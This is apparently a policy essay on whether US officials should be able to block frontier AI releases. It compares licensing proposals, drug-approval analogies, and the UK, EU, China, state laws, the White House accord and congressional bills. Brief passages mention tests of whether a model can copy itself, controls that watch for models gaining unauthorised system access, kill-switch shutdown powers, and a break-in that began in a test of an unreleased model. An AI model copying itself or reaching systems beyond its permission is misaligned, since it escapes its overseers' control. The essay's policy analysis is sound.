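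The exclusion of open models is a better argument that the government doesn't mean to control every release of a dangerous model, since it would hardly leave out the ones that can't be withdrawn once released. But the exclusion doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models are closed.

The administration's account also supports the defenders to some extent. Kupor said in October that the industry "bears a lot of responsibility" for ensuring its products are safe and properly vetted before release, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He described outside auditors who would report to company boards, with officials able to check the results and enforce the law. Developers would not need consent before a release but would be accountable for a bad one. Just Security adds that courts would quickly stop a formal permit process with no statute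 behind it, though they would have more difficulty stopping a series of informal phone calls.

Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought the order's regime was probably worse than none. In reply, thezvi argued that having no regime was no longer realistic, given the growing demand for regulation. That may be a good defence of the order, but it doesn't show that the scheme is voluntary.

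The critics are largely right about June and early July. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users, and OpenAI could not add a customer to its preview until an official agreed. Their case is weaker for the period since August. No public evidence shows that a developer has since held back a finished model while waiting for an official's consent, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra widely in November despite its high cyber rating. Secrecy may hide other cases, and Michael's remarks show that the threat remains. Still, the public record points more to two episodes in which developers needed permission than to a permanent requirement.

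### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment lets officials persuade a company to limit its speech but not coerce it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. One distributor withdrew the books. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court held that its system of informal censorship was unconstitutional.

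In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. In such cases, judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

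OpenAI would have had a mixed case over GPT-5.6. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman, and his department had just halted a rival's model, so his power was obvious. But there is no public record of what he said, and OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary. A developer that gave in after October would have a stronger case, because it could quote Michael on the consequences. Michael does not control export licences, but that would matter less, since the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either.

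The developer would also have to show that officials had used the pressure against speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Model weights are harder to classify because people don't generally read them for ideas. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

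The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues for broad protection because people use AI for so many kinds of expression. It warns that a president could use the same powers against a model he considered "too woke". The strength of the claim probably depends on what officials ask for. A court would likely give them considerable room to ask a developer to stop a model from writing exploits, because that restricts a function. Making a release conditional on different political answers would be much closer to the facts of *Vullo*.

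Secret criteria also make other challenges harder. A company normally challenges an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a final decision with legal effect, and a call asking the company to wait may not qualify. An export order is more formal, but Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control act from the usual judicial review. A company can still claim that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. But the government can ask a judge to examine classified evidence in private, and a developer cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. It also cannot easily show that officials treated a rival better if it does not know the criteria or the rival's score.

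When officials do not publish their reasons, a developer will find it harder to prove that a decision was wrong, but may find it easier to prove that the procedure was unfair. In the Ralls case on foreign investment, an appeals court required the government to share its unclassified evidence, and in *Bantam Books* the Supreme Court faulted the commission for its vague criteria and lack of notice and review. The Cato Institute therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that a company has no way to get to court without published reasons.

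If a developer is unwilling to sue, its customers could, but they would have to show that officials, rather than the developer's own judgement, had kept the model from them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lost because they could not show such a link.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle to a lawsuit than any of these rules. The NRA's case took six years to reach the Supreme Court, and an appeals court later gave Vullo immunity from damages. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. A developer that plans another launch within months will usually accept a short wait rather than sue the officials who may review its next model.

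## Whether release should require official clearance

Critics of the June order fear that testing will turn into a requirement to get official permission, but that would be bad only if officials should not have the power to stop a release. Some people think they should have it, including the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models officials stopped. Others want a law that requires tests but leaves the release decision to the developer. Official clearance goes further because it bars a release until an official approves it, as any licence does.

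### The case for a veto

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poisonous antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models much as the United States certifies aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the rest of the drug.

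Inspectors could not recover a model's weights once people had downloaded them. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in an evening, but attackers keep whatever they have found with it. In a letter published by Representative Latta's office, lawmakers point out that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had discovered were unpatched when it announced Mythos Preview in April. If the model had gone on general sale that day, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

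Developers also judge their own products. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them. Outside testers depend on those companies too. METR president Chris Painter told Congress in September that his group had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Nondisclosure agreements limit what such researchers can discuss, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

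Developers sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Hatheway argues that a safety regime should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. Olaizola Rosenblat adds that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates today and changes its mind later.

Hatheway also argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. This supports some consequence, but not necessarily a veto. She calls for a network of independent institutes, with their own computing power, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. A damning public report could drive away a developer's customers and help people harmed by its model in court. That might be enough for ordinary harms, but it would do little good if the damage exceeded what the developer could pay, or if nobody could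 trace an attack to its model.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. He also called for independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself.

That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of leading developers, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of models already in use, and that models spread. They asked for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. Licensing was one option for enforcement. Another was to give a supervisory authority the power to act against violations.

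In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The licence would therefore have depended more on the developer's practices than on official approval of each new model.

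None of these proposals became law. President Biden instead ordered developers to report on very large training runs, and *Certified Safe* noted in August 2024 that no existing model was large enough for the rule to apply. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for the American lead. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill later that year that would make developers take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that refused would be barred from deploying their models, but the bill would not require the department's approval for deployment.

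The senators' choice of GPT-4 as an example shows how quickly a licensing law can become outdated. Anyone can now download open models that are much more capable than GPT-4, so the law would have covered ordinary products by 2026 unless regulators had kept raising the threshold.

### What the proposals of 2026 would require

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, revived the idea on 6 May, when he said the White House was studying a possible order to have new models "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Taken literally, this is a strict form of clearance, because developers would have to prove safety and a doubtful model would stay off the market. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance to the idea from the industry and other parts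 of the White House. Even after the draft ruled out licensing, David Sacks worried that voluntary reviews would become mandatory, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, gave the signed order qualified support. He argued that having no regime was unrealistic, but that argument would support a duty to test as much as a licence requirement.

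OpenAI wants mandatory national rules for AI, but this does not amount to support for licensing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress in September for rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists evaluation gates before deployment among the demands. But the mandatory gate in Lehane's post is an internal one, which OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra before using it more widely inside the company.

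A blueprint that OpenAI published in June would require the most capable models to go through CAISI's evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff and skill. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reproduces much of the blueprint with commentary and concludes that in practice the system would be a well-funded government red team with a disclosure duty attached, not really a gate.

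Anthropic asked for more government control over releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. He published the essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Secretary halted Anthropic's newest models.

Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It would require developers to engage an independent evaluator if they train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In the version that gives an agency power over releases, the agency could act only on four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk despite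 the safeguards. It could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which needs a certificate before it can sell a new type, a developer that met its obligations could release a model without waiting for official approval.

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House on 13 October. They want CAISI's successor, CAISSI, to develop measurable safety standards and to become a federal test site, along with the Energy Department and the national laboratories. Universities and private evaluators would also test models. CyberScoop describes the letter as a call to mandate standards and testing but does not report that the senators asked for a power to stop releases.

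| Proposal | Would the developer have to accept testing? | Could officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by refusing the developer a licence |
| Hassett, 2026 | Yes, by implication | Yes, until the developer proved safety |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, by an independent evaluator | Only after a listed violation |
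| Cantwell and Rounds, 2026 | Apparently | No such power reported |

### The case against a veto

Clearance makes defenders wait along with attackers. Axios reported that the lawmakers who described the unpatched flaws also asked for wider defensive access to Mythos and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. The backlog of unpatched flaws is therefore a reason both to keep such models from attackers and to give them to more of the people who write patches. A regulator could clear a model for defenders first, but it would then be choosing the customers, as officials did with GPT-5.6.

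A veto could also protect the largest companies from competition. The Next Web argues that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to a handful of wealthy laboratories, and Anthropic's spending thresholds would have much the same effect. These limits would protect start-ups while they stay small, but Khan points out that the requirements would still act as a tollbooth when a company tried to reach the frontier. Requiring clearance would add to that burden, because a month's wait does more harm to a newcomer with one model than to a company with several on sale.

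The objection about foreign and open models is harder to answer. Görgen quotes Sacks as warning in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in July, so he was at least partly right. In August Senator Warner's office (2026) released a letter in which senators warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable. The senators objected to the unpredictability and asked for a clear public framework, so a licensing law with published criteria might satisfy them better than the present arrangement.

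The same is partly true of political misuse. Görgen contrasts the FDA, which takes public comment on its rules and must defend its decisions in court, with intelligence agencies that work in secret by default. Anthropic suggests an agency should have to sue before imposing remedies, and should hold equally capable models to the same standard. A statute with these limits would give developers more protection than they had in June. But officials would keep their export-control powers unless Congress restricted those too, so a developer might need to satisfy two sets of officials.

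The agencies would also need experts they do not have. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects a shortage of staff to limit it more than a shortage of computing power, because industry pays so much more. Most people with the right experience work for the developers, so hiring them calls for rules on conflicts of interest. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, but he thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

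If the testers fall behind, OpenAI's plan allows a model to be released untested, whereas requiring clearance would delay the release even if the model is harmless. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as the agency can use it only once per model.

### What drug approval needs in order to work

Two years before Hassett made his comparison, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the same idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments on a product and bases a government licence at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and many different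 parties build and adapt a model. They also thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these problems.

A company seeking drug approval applies to sell a particular compound at a particular dose for a particular illness. An AI product is harder to define because one model can be released with different safeguards to different customers, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator could clear a specific combination of weights, safeguards and customers, which might work for a closed model if the developer reported any changes. For an open model, the regulator would have to assume that users would remove the safeguards.

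Regulators and drug companies also need to agree on endpoints, the outcomes that a trial will measure. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks cybersecurity is the most promising area for agreeing on endpoints for AI models, since a model either exploits a flaw or does not. That is a good endpoint for capability, but a drug regulator wants to know whether patients end up better off, and the equivalent for a model is whether its release causes more successful attacks than it prevents. A score on a cyber range such as The Last Ones is at best a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Doctors have decades of data connecting those two, but no comparable data connects scores on The Last Ones with real attacks.

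Cyber testing also lacks a full equivalent of drug trials. Drug trials start with a few volunteers and grow, and a control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Cyber ranges are more like the laboratory work that comes before such trials. A closer equivalent would randomly give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group got into a test network. Limited release resembles an early trial, but the trusted partners are mostly defenders, so a month without harm is weak evidence about what criminals would do. There is also far less time for testing. Amodei puts the typical regulatory path for a drug at seven to eight years, while the median leading model since GPT-4 has kept its lead for about seven weeks.

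Finally, companies must believe that the regulator will refuse a bad product. The FDA gained the power to refuse in stages. After the Massengill deaths, a 1938 law gave it 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing the company could sell. From 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application for thalidomide, a sedative, incomplete. Each finding restarted the clock, and the drug was still unapproved when doctors abroad connected it with severe birth defects. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17, while thousands of children were affected elsewhere. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days, required evidence that drugs worked, and ended automatic approval when the deadline passed. Kelsey's success is good evidence for clearance, but it also shows that an official can block a product by repeatedly restarting the deadline,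 for good or bad reasons.

US officials can already stop a closed model, as they did with Fable 5, but they never published the evaluation behind that decision, so developers don't know what would lead them to block another model. And while the FDA can turn back an unapproved foreign drug at the border, nobody can do much about a foreign model that Americans download.

### What each side would have to show

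A veto adds something to mandatory testing only when a model is dangerous, the testers notice the danger, the developer would have released the model anyway, and attackers could not have used another one. As an invented example, suppose that 2 in every 100 leading models would each enable one major attack, that testers catch 80% of these models, that developers would ignore a quarter of the warnings, and that half the attacks would have happened anyway with other models. A veto would then prevent 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 more major attacks per 100 models than mandatory testing alone.

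If waiting for clearance cost $50 million per model, the delay would cost $5 billion for 100 models, and the veto would pay for itself only if a major attack did more than $25 billion of damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. The calculation leaves out safe models that officials would refuse and developers that would build better safeguards because they expected a veto. Even so, it shows that much of the disagreement is about how far an AI-assisted attack could exceed past ones and how often developers would ignore a warning.

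Supporters of clearance would have to show that test scores predict real attacks well enough to justify a refusal. They would also have to show that an agency could decide on time, and that a refusal would prevent harm for longer than the 4 to 7 months by which UK AISI says open models lag behind the leading models. Their argument would be much stronger if a developer had released a model against the testers' advice and serious harm had followed. No such case is publicly known, but the government keeps its findings secret, so one could have happened unnoticed.

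Opponents of required clearance would have to show that developers act on bad findings even when they are free to ignore them, across many releases and not just in the cases developers choose to announce. They would also need evidence that wide release speeds up repairs more than attacks, and a way to deal with a single developer that refuses to cooperate. If Congress adopted OpenAI's proposal to publish each finding with the developer's response, outsiders could at least count how often developers ignored a warning.

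## How other laws and agreements attach consequences to tests

Of the governments compared here, only China's routinely makes developers wait for an official decision before launching a model to the public. The others differ mainly in what officials may do after launch. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, has a new model that takes over a hardened test network in nearly every run, the consequences depend on where Alder sells the model.

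### Britain

In Britain, Alder would not have to do anything in response to the score. UK AISI could tell Alder what it had found, suggest fixes to the safeguards and help the National Cyber Security Centre warn defenders. It could not delay the launch, and Alder could have refused to give it access to the model.

This arrangement goes back to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but in December 2026 Britain still had no law giving the institute power over releases. British ministers also have less to threaten developers with than American officials do, because most of the leading developers are American and Britain could not take an American model off the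 world market with an export order.

Under the British arrangement, the public usually learns about a test only when the institute or the developer publishes something. This is the arrangement's weakness, because a developer that did not take part in testing would attract little notice.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

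A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the act. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. The code lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess. Each signatory defines its own risk levels in advance and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on sale, and does not have to wait for a reply before selling it.

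These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, and test a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to let the Commission test its model faces the same maximum.

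Under the act, Alder could lawfully sell a model that scored very high on hacking tests if it could show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Any dispute with the Commission would be about whether the risk was acceptable, and the EU's courts could review the outcome.

A developer might still hold a model back until the AI Office seemed satisfied, because a recall would be expensive. Foreign buyers of American businesses notified CFIUS, the committee on foreign investment, for a similar reason long before notification was required, but CFIUS clearance normally protected them from later action. The AI Office cannot give such clearance, so a developer gains less by waiting.

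The act also applies to open models that pose systemic risk, unlike the White House framework of August 2026 as sources describe it. However, a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### China

China's system is the closest to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. In practice, the requirement covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

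Chinese regulators expect companies to complete the filing for a large language model before launch, although the written rules appear to require only notification. Under the general rules for filing algorithms, a company files within ten working days after starting its service, and the regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain why it won't. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, when it had official approval, and by the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 generative services. Officials can order a service that breaks the rules to suspend operation.

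The *Interim Measures* mention licences separately, in Article 23, as something other laws may require. China therefore has what is in practice a system of consent, although its rules call it a filing. Critics say the United States also has such a system, which its officials call voluntary.

The tests mostly assess what a model says. A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national one, requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as undermining the socialist system, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer.

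None of these figures measures whether a model can break into a network, so Alder's score on a cyber range would not decide whether its filing was accepted. The rules also exempt companies that don't offer their service to the public in China. The Chinese system shows that a government can make hundreds of services wait for consent, but it is poor evidence about whether officials could judge hacking ability the same way.

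### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part.

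Alder's score would have legal consequences in California mainly through Alder's own promises. Suppose its framework says it will not release a model able to take over a hardened network until it has added stronger safeguards. If Alder releases such a model without them, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is much less than the cost of delaying a frontier model. Alder can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

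The Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That part of the definition does not clearly cover a model that helps a criminal work much faster while the criminal directs each step. Cyber ranges test a model working alone, so they suit this definition. Tests of how much a model helps a person may matter more to the police.

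New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor can tell the public that a developer broke its own rules, which California's law does not guarantee, but the developer still decides when to release a model.

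In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have launched models without certification, but would have had a reason to seek it because it offered a defence against some lawsuits. In autumn 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Official approval of auditors restricts developers much less than official approval of models, because a developer that dislikes one auditor can hire another.

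### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for attempts to gain access to systems they should not enter;
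2. an internal team to check that the controls work and repair them;
3. an independent external auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

If Alder had signed the accord, its high score would have gone to its own board committee. The accord gives the government no power over what the committee does next. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep to self-regulation for these companies. Crowell & Moring note that the accord does not yet support writing its commitments into law, and suggests only that this may make sense "over time".

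The companies met officials on 3 December and set their first dates. By 31 December they will form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place, according to CNA. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. So the auditors will start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. That is workable if they spend January getting to know the companies, but their early reports may not be very useful.

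Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the accord nonbinding, and a company that missed a deadline would break no law. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against the company if it deceived the public about missing the deadline, and the commission's chairman is one of the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

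The accord and the June order address different stages of the same problem. Government testers may examine a model before release under the order, while a private auditor examines the company's controls under the accord. Nobody has said publicly whether the auditor will see the government's results.

### Bills in Congress

The most comprehensive federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to Trahan's office (2026). For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)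 reports. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft's authors split it up because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share in July. In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote of the full House in December. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. By then this Congress had about three weeks of work left, according to the schedule in The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). Bills that do not pass in that time lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in January.

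The rules for frontier models are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on larger developers. Large developers would have to report incidents and publish a safety framework that includes how they decide on deployment. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess their governance and safeguards. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

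Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and have 180 days to write the main rules, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Developers would not need a licence, and Alder would not need a passing grade from the verifier to launch.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an exception for emergencies, a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would also cover the model's development and its use inside the company. In June Lutnick had to rely on export law to halt Fable 5, and his letter formally applied only to foreign users. This bill would give his office an explicit power that applies to everyone and a standard that a court could apply. A high cyber score would be evidence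 for such an order, but "imminent" suggests that officials would need more than a score, such as a known failure of the safeguards.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The main change is that her outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws. The July version would bar states from putting new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Illinois' audits could probably survive under such a federal minimum, but under the July version they might not, unless the federal audit duty replaced them. Companies can fairly complain about following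 several sets of rules, but Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the panel Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a ban on new state rules would do most harm if Congress then failed to update its own.

The American AI Security Act would attach the strictest consequences to a test. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but they could deploy it if the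 government missed its deadline.

If the NSA missed its deadline, Alder's wait would end anyway. But if the NSA recommended on day 29 that Alder rebuild its safeguards, Alder would have to do so before launching, which amounts to a licence with conditions. The bill also shares a weakness with the 1938 drug law, because each "substantial modification" could start another review.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a reasonable point about classified threats, but the NSA would need a much larger testing staff to review every substantial modification of every covered model. The FRONTIER Act avoids that burden by relying on private verifiers, but they depend on developers for their fees.

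Other proposals respond to harm rather than to test results. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems offered to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the event that prompted it, the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before the bill was introduced.

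Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October takes the opposite approach. It calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, with audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Depending on a bill's wording, a developer that failed an audit could be required to disclose the failure or be barred from releasing the model. Cantwell may get to choose that wording, because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and her party takes control of the Senate in January.

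### The arrangements side by side

The table covers arrangements that had taken effect by December 2026, plus the New York and Illinois state laws, whose main duties start later. It omits the federal bills, which do not yet bind anyone.

| Arrangement | Is testing compulsory? | Is consent needed before release? | Who decides on release? | What is published? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
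| UK AISI | No | No | The developer | Selected results | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | The developer, but the Commission may later restrict or recall | Little by law, since the main report goes to the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| China's filing system | Yes, mainly of content | Yes, in practice | The cyberspace regulator | A list of accepted services | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
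| California, New York and Illinois | Developers assess risk by their own methods, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | No | The developer | Safety frameworks and, in California, a report with each new model | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | By promise only | No | The developer, under its board's oversight | No test results promised | None for breaking the promise |
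| US order of June 2026 | No | No, on its text | The developer, subject to other federal powers | Nothing required | None under the order |

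## Designs that keep testing a measurement

The official who sets up a testing programme decides who sees a score, how long a developer waits and what happens if it refuses. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, and she thinks the difference between governing and merely reserving discretion is largely procedural. The official can write most of the safeguards into each developer's agreement with the testers. But that agreement may not bind departments that haven't signed it, so only a statute can make promises about export controls and contracts fully credible.

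### Before the first model arrives

The people who run the tests should not work for anyone who can block exports or award contracts. This requires a separate chain of command and a short list of who may receive results, including the developer and the agencies that defend government networks. Licensing and contracting officials would see a result only if the head of testing signed an emergency referral. A tester who asked for two more weeks would then have no way to threaten the developer.

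The American arrangement is very different from this. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, answers to the same Secretary of Commerce as BIS, the export-control bureau. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that two former officials said in November that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more money and prominence, but it also puts the testers closer to officials who can act against a developer. Another sign of failure is an export decision that uses a test result without a referral. The head of BIS pointed to CAISI when a House member asked about his analysis of Fable 5.

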